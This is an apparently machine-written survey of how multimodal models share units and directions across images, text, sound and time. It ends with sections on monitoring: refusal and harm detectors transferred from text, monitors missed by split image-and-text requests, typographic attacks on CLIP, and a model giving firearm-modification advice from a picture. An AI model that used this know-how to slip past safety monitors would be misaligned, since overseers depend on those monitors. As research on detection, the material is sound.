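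A text direction may not work on images even when the descriptions match. When Rajaram and colleagues pushed image tokens along directions derived from pictures, the model's descriptions changed in predictable ways. For example, pushing a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. Directions derived from the class names did no better than random ones. This may be because text-like features become common in the later layers, after the model has copied what it needs from the image tokens. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected how coherent the descriptions were, which suggests that the model had finished copying by then, although a coherent description can still be wrong.

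Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found a large overlap between the latents active when LLaVA 1.5 answered a question such as "What is a clock?" and those active when it described a picture of a clock. They call the result preliminary. It is weak evidence for shared image features because, in the picture condition, they recorded the latents from the model's written response, so both sets could reflect text about clocks.

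The number of latents counted as multimodal depends heavily on how a match is defined, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) shows. The study examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents in an SAE for a version of LLaVA-NeXT. For each latent, a larger model described any common feature it could find in the five image samples and five text samples that activated it most strongly. This method identified 2,291 textual latents, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones.

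Only 249 latents had both an image description and a text description. Lanza and colleagues called a latent multimodal if two models both rated the similarity of its descriptions above 0.8, and 132 latents passed. A threshold of 0.7 raises the count to 223 (90 per cent), and a threshold of 0.9 lowers it to 23 (9 per cent). The other 117 latents at 0.8 had descriptions that did not match well. Some of them may be cross-modal mixtures, but the study assigned each to whichever modality had the better-fitting description, so it had no category for mixtures. The descriptions may also match more often than they should, because the larger model saw the accompanying question and answer when it described images, and the accompanying image when it described text.

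Latents also tend to respond less cleanly to images than to text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) scores how well latents in an SAE for layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL keep to a single meaning, and reports 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text. A latent for park benches, for example, might also fire on the grass around them, so it could look like a mixture even if the model represents benches cleanly in both modalities.

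Liao and colleagues' structured SAE groups neighbouring image patches that attend to one another into regions and adds two penalties. The first discourages a latent from firing in several regions. A latent active at strength 1 in two regions adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while two latents active at that strength in one region each add 1 + 1 = 2. The second encourages each region to use only a few latents. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. That gain is partly to be expected, because training used the same kind of regions as the test. Better evidence of improvement is that latents with consistent image and text descriptions became 4.3 per cent more common at layer 5, although both penalties applied only to images. Liao and colleagues used language models to write and compare those descriptions.

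### From latents back to units

Most of these SAEs are trained on CLIP's output vectors or a backbone's token vectors. No activation function gives the coordinates of these vectors a special role, so the latents are not evidence about single units. Even an SAE trained on a feed-forward layer would find directions, which can each involve many units.

In the rotated two-unit code described earlier, the audio value lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the visual value along (0.71, −0.71). If the two values are rarely active together, a successful SAE gives each its own latent, so each latent represents one modality even though each unit responds to both. Conversely, suppose one unit fires only for dog photos and another only for the written word "dog". An SAE with a strong reward for sharing latents between modalities may merge these features into a single bimodal latent along (0.71, 0.71), which loses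 half of each feature's squared length.

An SAE's latents can also be an incomplete list of the features a model uses. Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and tested the model on questions about pictures. Replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly, but replacing all tokens lowered it almost to chance. They suspect that the questions differed too much from the captions used to train the SAE.

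Latents are still useful for choosing which units to test. With an SAE trained on a feed-forward layer, researchers can measure how much of a latent's squared length lies on each unit. If 90 per cent of a bimodal "dog" latent lies on one unit, that unit is a good candidate for a shared-concept unit, and switching it off should make the model worse at recognizing dogs in both modalities. If the length is spread over hundreds of units, the model may share the concept across modalities without any single unit encoding it.

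## Networks built with separate parts for sound, vision and time

In a fusion layer or a backbone, training determines which modality or modalities each unit encodes. A designer can instead decide this in advance for some units by giving each modality its own layers or weights. If accuracy then falls, sharing units between modalities was probably useful. Otherwise, the designer knows which modality those units serve without having to test each one.

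### Joining sound and pictures early or late

Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, varied the layer at which sound and pictures meet. Their network slides a small window over an image and, at each position, keeps a memory that it updates as the sound arrives. In the first layer, the gates that control this memory depend on a weighted sum of the form

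W_v v + W_h h + W_a a + b,

where v is the image patch under the window, h is the hidden state from the previous moment and a is the current slice of sound. First-layer units can therefore respond to both modalities. To delay fusion until the second layer or the final, fully connected layers, Barnum and colleagues fixed some of the weights at zero.

The network had to identify a digit from a handwritten image and a recording of the same digit, both with added noise. Fusing the two inputs in the first layer was at least as accurate as fusing them in the final layers at every noise level tested. It was also more accurate than fusing them in the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. Fusion was delayed by fixing weights at zero, which also removes connections, so some of the advantage of first-layer fusion may come from having more weights to train.

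Early fusion did not make the network use both inputs equally. After training with fairly clean images and noisy sound, its accuracy hardly changed when the sound got worse. The output also depended on different modalities at different times. The recordings began with silence, so the ten output units at first reflected only the image, and anyone who measured them only then would have classed them as visual. In one noisy example, the network confused a 3 with other digits, especially 6, until the sound arrived and the unit for 3 dominated.

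Early and late fusion performed almost equally well in a larger comparison using images and text. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch. Their late-fusion models have a separate image encoder in front of the backbone, while the early-fusion models pass image patches to the backbone through a single linear layer. In both designs, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, and the gap closed as the models grew. After fine-tuning, late-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.8 per cent on questions about images, and early-fusion models of the same size averaged 47.6 per cent.

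Using an image encoder, whose units can only encode images, therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in these experiments. The best model for a given amount of computation was larger with an encoder than without one, and the backbone after the encoder could still mix modalities. The study did not include sound or added noise, so it does not test Barnum and colleagues' finding that early fusion makes a network more robust.

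### MultiModN: one modality after another

Most fusion layers receive the outputs of all the encoders at once. Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023), in *MultiModN*, connect the encoders in a chain instead. The network keeps a vector called the state. Each encoder takes the current state and the input from its own modality, and computes a new state of the same size:

s_i = e_i(s_{i−1}, x_i).

Small decoders can make a prediction from any of these states. If a patient has no X-ray, the network skips the X-ray encoder. The parallel network that Swamy and colleagues used for comparison substitutes neutral values for the missing data.

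The two designs were about equally accurate on ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting. Both used the same pretrained feature extractors, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fusion method.

MultiModN and the parallel network behaved differently when missing data were misleading. Swamy and colleagues removed one modality from the training data of some hospital patients, all from the same diagnostic class, so that its absence helped to predict the diagnosis. In the test set, they removed it from patients in the other class. At the highest level of missing data, the parallel network's AUROC fell to 0.385, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while MultiModN's fell by only about 10 per cent. MultiModN skips the encoder for a missing input, so it had not learned to treat the absence as evidence.

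An observer can also see how the prediction changes after each modality in the chain, but these changes depend on the order. Suppose an X-ray and a doctor's notes both show an enlarged heart. The X-ray might raise the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and the notes might then raise it to 0.92. If the notes came first, they might account for most of the increase instead. Swamy and colleagues also run each encoder alone, which removes the effect of order but misses any information that only a combination of modalities provides. By this measure, text was the most important input for two heart conditions.

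MultiModN has a separate encoder for each modality, but the encoders share the units of the state. The second encoder can change every value that the first one produced, so a state unit may encode one modality, a shared concept or a mixture. Swamy and colleagues calculate that the network's modularity approaches the maximum of 1 as they add modalities and tasks, but they define the modules in advance from the network's wiring, so the score does not measure what the units learn.

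### Experts and routers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's feed-forward layer with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router computes

p = softmax(W_r h)

from the token's vector h. The softmax function turns the router's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer runs the K experts with the largest shares, rescales those shares to sum to 1 and uses them to weight the experts' outputs. If K = 2 and the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Each expert has its own hidden units, so if an expert receives only image patches, all its units are active only on image patches.

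A designer can also replace the learned router with a fixed rule that sends image tokens through one feed-forward network and text tokens through another. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes designs between these extremes, including ones that combine experts for each modality with shared experts. *LongMoE* (2026), a medical model, has five shared experts and one each for imaging, clinical data and genetics. The three modality-specific experts were most active for patients who had the matching kind of data, as the design largely required.

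### Do experts specialise without being told to?

Shukor and colleagues gave some of their early-fusion models eight experts per layer and a router that assigned each token to one expert without being given the token's modality. They scored each expert's split between image and text tokens with the same 1 − H formula as Eastwood and colleagues' disentanglement score. An expert that receives equal numbers of image and text tokens scores 0, and one that receives 90 per cent image tokens scores 0.53. Average scores were high in the early layers, lower in the middle layers and higher again in the last layers.

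*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined three released models using equal numbers of image patches and text tokens. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the experts formed two clusters. Text accounted for at most 5 per cent of activations in 462 experts and for 60 to 65 per cent in another 433. Gemma 4 also had two clusters, but most experts in Kimi-VL showed no strong preference for images or text.

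The second cluster is weaker evidence of specialisation than the first. Every token activates the same number of experts, so half of all activations must come from text. If a fifth of the experts processed only image patches and all experts processed the same number of tokens, the remaining experts would average 62.5 per cent text. The experts at 60 to 65 per cent may therefore be general ones that process more text because many of the image patches are routed to other experts.

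The text tokens came from text-only datasets, so they contained no information copied from images. However, the image and text datasets also differed in topic. One image dataset consisted of flower pictures and one text dataset of legal questions, so an expert that specialized in flowers would have looked like an image expert.

Marsili and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL's experts are less specialised because it has 64 per layer, compared with 128 in the other two models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shukor and colleagues found specialised experts in models with only eight per layer.

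Routing can also separate different kinds of image. *MoEMB* (2026) adapts a model with 256 experts per layer to produce vectors for search. Routing differed about three times as much between sets of inputs of different types as between sets that differed only in task. Photographs and videos shared many experts, but scanned document pages, which are also images, went largely to others. As in the models of Shukor and colleagues, the separation faded with depth and returned at the last layer.

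Some experts may process the same topic in both images and text. Marsili and colleagues multiplied each expert's router weights by the model's output matrix to find the words closest to those weights. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this method identified 23 medical experts, which as a group were most active on medical datasets for both image patches and text tokens. Some of these experts could still process only medical images and others only medical text, so the group result does not show that each one is a shared-concept expert. Even an expert that processes both can contain units of all three kinds.

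Experts do not always specialise. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the router in an emotion-recognition model effectively used only 1.9 of seven experts on average. In the worst run, two experts received 99.1 per cent of the test samples. Letting the modalities influence each other before routing raised the effective number to 3.3 but did not improve accuracy, so using more experts does not necessarily help.

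### What fixed separation costs

Shukor and colleagues also compared learned routing with separate feed-forward networks for images and text. Learned routing gave clearly better results on captioned images and on documents that mix images with text.

This is the most direct evidence here that keeping the modalities apart reduces performance, but the comparison has a confound. The paper describes the separated models as having one feed-forward network for each modality, while the others have eight experts and a learned router that sends each token to one of them. Each token therefore uses one network in both cases, but the separated models have fewer networks available. A fairer comparison would reserve four experts for images and four for text, with a learned router within each group.

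The specialisation scores suggest that separation would do the least harm in the first layers. If image experts and text experts develop there anyway, fixing that division should change little. In the middle layers, where the experts share more, separation would prevent sharing that training tends to produce. Even with separation, units in a text-only network could respond to image information that attention had copied into text tokens.

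### Channels for time, height and width

A model that receives a video also needs the time of each frame and sound as input. Several Qwen models supply this information through fixed channels in their attention layers.

Attention compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, divides both vectors into pairs of channels and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. One pair contributes

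|q||k| cos(φ + θΔ)

to the attention score, where φ is the angle between the query and key pairs before rotation, Δ is the difference in position and θ is the pair's rotation speed. Ordinary RoPE uses one position number per token. The multimodal version uses three, for time, height and width, and assigns each channel pair to one of them.

A configuration file for Qwen2.5-VL on Hugging Face lists the split as 16, 24 and 24. In each attention head, the first 16 pairs of channels encode time, and height and width have 24 pairs each. These add up to the 64 pairs in a head, because the model's vectors have 2,048 channels divided among 16 heads, or 128 channels per head.

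The pairs rotate at different speeds. Numbered from 0 to 63, pair n turns by 1,000,000^(−n/64) radians per position. Pair 0 completes a full turn in 6.3 positions and pair 15 in 160, so all the time channels rotate quickly. Later Qwen models instead use 24 pairs for time and 20 each for height and width. AWS Neuron's documentation gives their order as time, height, width, repeated 20 times, with four more time pairs at the end. Applying the same speeds to both layouts gives these ranges:

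| | Positions per full turn, separate blocks | Positions per full turn, interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6.3 to 160 | 6.3 to 5.1 million |
| Height | 199 to 28,500 | 7.8 to 1.7 million |
| Width | 35,300 to 5.1 million | 9.7 to 2.1 million |

In the block layout, even the fastest width pair turns by only 0.4 degrees across an image 40 patches wide, so the width channels barely distinguish the left side from the right. The image encoder may already have stored that information in the patch vectors, however.

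Time has the opposite problem. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes time positions 40 milliseconds apart, so the slowest time pair in the block layout would repeat every 6.4 seconds. The 16 pairs together can still distinguish longer intervals, as the hands of a clock do, but no single pair changes steadily over a minute. *VideoRoPE* (2025) found that attention through the time channels was limited to local information, and assigned the slowest channels to time instead.

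Interleaving gives all three axes both fast and slow channels. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the uneven speeds of the block layout had made long videos harder to understand, and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also cites difficulty with long sequences. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) says the imbalance might lead a model to process the three axes differently. Interleaving may not be enough, because *HoPE* (2025) argues that all existing ways of allocating speeds become unreliable over long contexts.

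### From time channels to written timestamps

Qwen3-VL keeps the three-way division of channels, but its time positions no longer represent seconds. Instead, it puts a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of video frames. According to the technical report, positions tied to real time became very large and widely spaced in long videos, and learning them required training videos with many different frame rates.

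Qwen3.5-Omni uses both methods. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes time positions 160 milliseconds apart and written timestamps placed before video patches and at random points in the audio. Written timestamps are ordinary text tokens, so the units that process them also process other text. Both models' designers found that a dedicated channel for time worked less well on its own than adding time to the text.

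How accurately a model locates events in time also depends on its training. In *AVTrace* (2026), Qwen3-Omni placed an event within half a second of the correct time in 25.3 per cent of cases, and Gemma 4 E4B did so in 15.0 per cent. Further training on timing tasks raised Gemma's score to 25.9 per cent.

### Do the time channels also carry content?

The equation for the attention score shows that a time channel carries information about content as well as time. The lengths |q| and |k| and the angle φ depend on the tokens' content, while θΔ depends on the difference in time. If a query and key point in the same direction in one pair (φ = 0), a time difference that turns the pair by 90 degrees reduces its contribution to zero. If φ is −90 degrees, the same time difference raises the contribution from zero to its maximum. The channel therefore helps the model find particular content at a particular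 distance in time.

The channels' role also depends on the modality. Each word has the same position number on all three axes, so the channels reserved for time, height and width all encode word order in text. A height channel also encodes rows in pictures, so it mixes modalities by design. However, it is not a unit in the sense used for feed-forward layers, because no activation function acts on it.

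This double role means a word has a height and width position even though it has no location in the picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether that helps the model connect words to parts of an image. They first proved that no single set of positions can remove the effect while preserving the patches' positions relative to one another. Suppose a word is at height 5 and two patches are at heights 2 and 9. Their offsets from the word are −3 and 4, which differ by 7, the distance between the patches. If the word's attention treats both offsets identically, the positions no longer distinguish the patches from each other either.

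Liu and colleagues therefore used one set of positions for attention between patches and another for attention between words and patches, which let them remove either effect separately. Positions between patches helped the model locate fine details. Spatial positions between words and patches added little and sometimes reduced performance, so separating the modalities in this way did almost no harm.

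### Testing a unit for time

Assigning channels to time does not show that any hidden unit tracks it. *Multi-Modal Time Series Prediction via Mixture of Modulated Experts* (2026) comes somewhat closer to showing this, with a model that routes seven data series among experts. The router sent two series with distinctive patterns mainly to one expert and the other five mainly to another. But it sorted the series by how they changed, which is part of their content, and an expert that recognises a rapid rise need not encode when the rise happens.

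Written timestamps allow a better test, in which an experimenter could change only the timestamps while keeping every frame fixed, and then change only the frames. Kleinman and colleagues' measure, which compares a unit's sensitivity to two inputs, would then apply directly. If a unit's activity has a variance of 9 when only the timestamps change and 1 when only the frames change, it scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, so it responds mostly to the timestamps but also somewhat to the frames.

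Such a unit might still respond to numbers in general. If it reacts the same way to "50 seconds" and "50 apples", it encodes the number 50, not a time. For a model that receives time only through its position channels, the experimenter could shift the time positions without changing any tokens. If a unit tracks time in both kinds of test, that would be much stronger evidence that it encodes time than a response only to the written number.

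## What mixed units mean for explaining and monitoring a model

If a unit responds the same way to "50 seconds" and "50 apples", the label "time" is misleading. That mistake may be harmless in a description of the network, but it can be serious when someone relies on the label for an alarm system or for an edit meant to remove something from the model.

### Labels that hold in one modality

Suppose a researcher labels a unit "dog" from photographs and then uses it to search sound recordings. The search works if the unit encodes the concept of a dog across both images and sound. It misses barks if the unit responds only to images, and it flags doorbells if the unit responds to both dog photos and doorbell sounds. The label fits the photographs equally well in all three cases.

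Labels from text and images often disagree. Lanza and colleagues had both kinds of label for some latents, and for nearly half of those, a label based on text alone would have been wrong or incomplete for images.

A label can also be misleading within one modality. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Most inputs that activate Claude's "Golden Gate Bridge" latent have nothing to do with the bridge. In CLIP, OpenAI found an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America and a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism. A filter that used the "immigration" unit to find pictures about immigration might flag ordinary street scenes from Peru.

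### Detectors trained on text

Harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images or recordings, so it would be convenient to train a detector on text and use it on everything. A simple detector multiplies an activation vector x by a direction d and raises an alarm if the score d·x passes a threshold. For an image, write x = m + sc, where m is the average image vector, c is the direction of "harmful" in images and s is its strength. The score is then

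d·x = d·m + s(d·c).

If d·c is near zero, the detector cannot separate harmful images from harmless ones. If d·m is large, it may flag every image. For example, suppose harmless text scores 0, harmful text scores 2, and the threshold is 1. If images score 3 higher than the matching text, harmless images score 3 and harmful ones 5. The direction still separates them perfectly, but the detector flags both unless we subtract 3 from image scores.

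In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction by taking the average activation for text requests that a model refused and subtracting the average for requests it accepted. They then strengthened each image activation's component along that direction and asked three vision-language models for captions. At the vast majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over to images. But when the change was made at layer 10 of Gemma 3, the model also refused 96.4 per cent of the safe images. The activations for safe and unsafe images both lay far along the refusal direction, apparently just because they came from images.

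As a remedy, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for plain images in random colours, which contain no objects to recognise. Safe and unsafe images then separated better in all three models. A method built on this step increased Qwen3-VL's refusals on a test of harmful video requests by 59.4 per cent, without using any harmful images or videos for training.

A refusal direction found using text can work almost as well on speech. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, fitted one direction to written requests and another to the same requests in speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, their cosine similarity was 0.76. When the model processed speech, removing the text direction had 99 per cent as much effect on its tendency to refuse as removing the speech direction. When it processed text, removing the speech direction had 73 per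 cent as much effect as removing the text direction. The text direction therefore seems to include almost everything that matters for refusing spoken requests, while the speech direction misses part of what matters for refusing written ones.

All the recordings in the main test were written requests read aloud by a synthetic voice, so the model may have turned the speech into something like a transcript and processed that. The result may not extend to a threatening tone of voice or the sound of a gunshot. *OmniGuard* (2025) also hints that a model's handling of speech depends on text. Its guard model, trained to recognise unsafe content, generalised well to modalities left out of its training, but leaving out text made it worse at judging a spoken version of a text dataset.

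Danger shown in a picture is a harder case. In a pilot test reported in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 98.3 per cent of responses were safe when the words revealed the danger, but only 53.3 per cent were safe when the picture did. The researchers also read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL. In 37 per cent, the answer ignored the dangerous object, and in the other 63 per cent, the model responded to the object but not to the danger. For example, when asked how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item", it identified a firearm and gave general advice on swapping them.

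The second kind of failure shows that a model can share the concept "firearm" between pictures and words without the picture activating what the word would activate next. A detector for firearms might therefore transfer to images when a detector for dangerous requests does not. Xiao and colleagues partly corrected this failure by adding directions derived from harmful text, which made the models more likely to refuse the requests they had missed. The directions also tended to increase refusals of harmless requests, though much less at some layers.

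Some harmful requests consist of a picture and a question that are each harmless alone. A monitor that checks the two modalities separately will pass both. To catch such a request, a monitor needs a mixed unit or direction, one that responds to the combination.

### Steering pictures with directions from text

Text directions can also improve what a model reports about a picture, much as activity patterns from written sentences changed how audio models labelled sounds. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, went back to the text-only models from which three vision-language models had been built. They averaged the activations for words about spatial relations, subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences, and added the difference to the vision-language models' activations. The table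 gives accuracy on questions about where objects are, in per cent:

| Tokens steered | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 79.3 | 73.3 |
| Text | 83.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Image | 78.7 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Both | 81.3 | 83.3 | 80.7 |

Most of the gain comes from steering the text tokens. This could help by improving how the model processes the question, even if words and pictures share no direction. Steering only the image tokens is a better test of sharing, and it helped two models a little and made the third slightly worse. Gains in counting were even smaller, at most 3.3 points.

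The evidence is clearer for colour. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction, taken from the text model, to the image tokens. As they increased the strength, the model's top answer moved from yellow to orange to red. But Rajaram and colleagues found that directions derived from class names steered LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens no better than random ones, so transfer may depend on the concept, the model and the layer.

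### Edits that reach too far or not far enough

Removing a mixed unit to erase a model's concept of dogs may also harm its recognition of doorbells. If the removed unit responds only to images, the model can still identify dogs from barks or the word "dog".

Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, provide a test of the first problem. They wanted to stop LLaVA 1.5 from producing abusive language by weakening certain feed-forward units. Each unit gets a score a, the chance that a random toxic example activates it more than a random harmless one. If a is above 0.5, the method multiplies the unit's activity by 2(1 − a), so a unit with a score of 0.8 keeps 40 per cent of its activity. They compared scores from text alone with scores from images and text together:

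| Examples used to score the units | Harmful replies | Replies under 50 tokens | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
| Images and text | 6% | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

Both versions suppressed harmful replies equally well, but the text-based version often cut the model's answers short. This may be because some units that look "toxic" in text also help produce ordinary answers about pictures. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not examine what those units respond to. The comparison may also overstate how well the text-based version works, since a reply that stops after a few words is less likely to contain anything harmful.

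There is less direct evidence for the second problem, an edit that stays in one channel. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that can answer questions about images and draw them. Training a small set of added weights on Welsh text barely improved how well the model's drawings matched Welsh prompts. The score rose from 10.66 to 11.14, compared with about 26 for English prompts. The model answered 15 of 28 Welsh questions about pictures correctly before training and 13 after. What it had learned from text did not seem to transfer to tasks involving images.

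This is weak evidence about removal, because the study added knowledge instead of deleting it. The paper also notes that the model may have failed the Welsh test because it could hardly follow instructions in Welsh at all, in which case the test did not measure transfer. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* found the opposite pattern for single facts. Editing units chosen for image questions also changed most text-only answers. The only safe check is to test an edited model with every kind of input that could convey the concept.

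### Sound that a model encodes but does not use

A detector can be accurate even when it relies on information that the model does not use. Foo and Lee could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer they tested in the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the relevant direction at layer 8 had only about a seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together had 85 per cent of the layer 16 effect, perhaps because later layers can compensate for a change to a single layer.

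In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (April 2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues examined how the same model uses sound. They took 500 video clips, replaced the soundtrack in half of them with one from another clip, and had the model describe the picture and sound. A language model scored the descriptions against human captions. The score for sound was 60 per cent with the original soundtracks and 23 per cent with the swapped ones. In one clip, footage of a helicopter was paired with the sound of a baby crying, and the model reported the "clear and distinct" sound of a helicopter.

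The missing sounds were often still present inside the model. When the researchers decoded the vectors at the audio tokens into words, the words scored 61.4 per cent for covering the sounds in the clip. This score is not strictly comparable with the one for the model's descriptions, because a long list of decoded words has more chances to include the right sound than a short description does. The researchers also blocked the words being generated from drawing on the video tokens in a window of late layers, and the score for swapped soundtracks recovered by about half, approaching the level for the original ones.

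The bias may come from training. Selvakumar and colleagues gave the same pictures, without sound, to the vision-language model most similar to Qwen2.5-Omni. That model's top three choices included 85 per cent of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds. Some agreement is expected because half of the clips had their original sound, so a picture of a helicopter, for example, came with the sound of a helicopter.

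*From Senses to Decisions*, from June 2026, disputes the importance of late layers. It used multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos, blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. Information from sound and pictures reached the question's tokens in the middle layers and later passed from those tokens to the last token. In the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a sharp rise in attention to video at layer 31 went to a few tokens that attract attention whatever they contain. Blocking all text tokens from attending to sound and video from that layer onwards changed accuracy only from 42.24 to 42.52 per cent.

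The two studies used the same model but different tasks. A multiple-choice question specifies what the model has to find, so the model can gather that information early, in the question's tokens. A request to describe everything gives less guidance, and the model may have to draw on the video and sound again as it writes. Because the June study did not use swapped soundtracks, it does not show where pictures override sound.

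*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) compared how well models extract information from an input with how well they use it to answer a question. Hiding some of the input tokens hardly affected extraction but clearly made answers less accurate, especially when the hidden tokens were the ones most similar to the response tokens. Having each model write a description of its inputs before answering, with the original sound and images still available, improved results by an average of 7.29 per cent across seven models. In the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the average over four scores rose from 56.4 to 64.0.

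Letting the model reconsider its first answer helped much less, so extra thinking time does not explain the whole gain. Results got worse when the descriptions replaced the original inputs, which means the descriptions left out useful information. Asking the model to describe the sound also changes how it processes the recording and may lead it to extract new information, so the improvement does not prove that the knowledge was already present but unused in the activations of the first attempt.

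Given these results, an active "siren" unit is no evidence that the siren will affect the model's answer. But someone monitoring the model can still use that unit to detect a siren that the answer leaves out.

### Written words that act like objects

A unit that responds to a concept in more than one format also gives an attacker another way to activate it. In 2021, OpenAI made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding "$$$" to the image, which activated a finance unit that also responds to piggy banks. Later layers received the same signal from the symbols as from a real piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks. They needed no access to the model's weights, and pen and paper were often enough to carry them out.

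These examples show a weakness of one image encoder and do not give a failure rate for current models. Researchers still test newer systems with pictures that contain words, but usually to see whether the model gives harmful answers. In Wang and colleagues' test of LLaVA 1.5, which has a CLIP encoder, 44 per cent of replies were harmful when the pictures included words, against 45 per cent overall, so the words made little difference. Written words had too much influence on how CLIP classified objects. Xiao and colleagues found almost the reverse problem in Qwen3-VL, where a dangerous object in a picture had too little influence on whether the model refused.

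### Whether single units still matter

Most of these transfer tests used directions, and none required a single unit to have a clear meaning. If a direction can detect harmful requests in speech, it matters little for monitoring whether the units behind it are mixed. Saha and colleagues' results support this view, since functions that looked thoroughly mixed in single units could be separated in subspaces.

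But researchers have to find the directions first, and which directions they find depends on their examples. When Foo and Lee replaced the harmless requests they had generated from templates with more natural ones, the effect of removing the direction at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Part of the original direction had probably captured how the requests were phrased. A model's set of units is fixed, and anyone can record their activity without fitting anything. Two researchers who study unit 1,000 are therefore studying the same thing, although the label they give it still depends on their examples, as the two versions of *SGM* show.

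The activation function is the other reason to look at units. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit is −3, and steering along some direction adds 2. The sum is now −1, so the unit's output is still zero. Adding another 2 brings the sum to 1, and the unit begins to affect the rest of the network. Knowing the direction is therefore not enough to predict the effect of steering. One also has to know which units the steering moves past zero and what else those units respond to.
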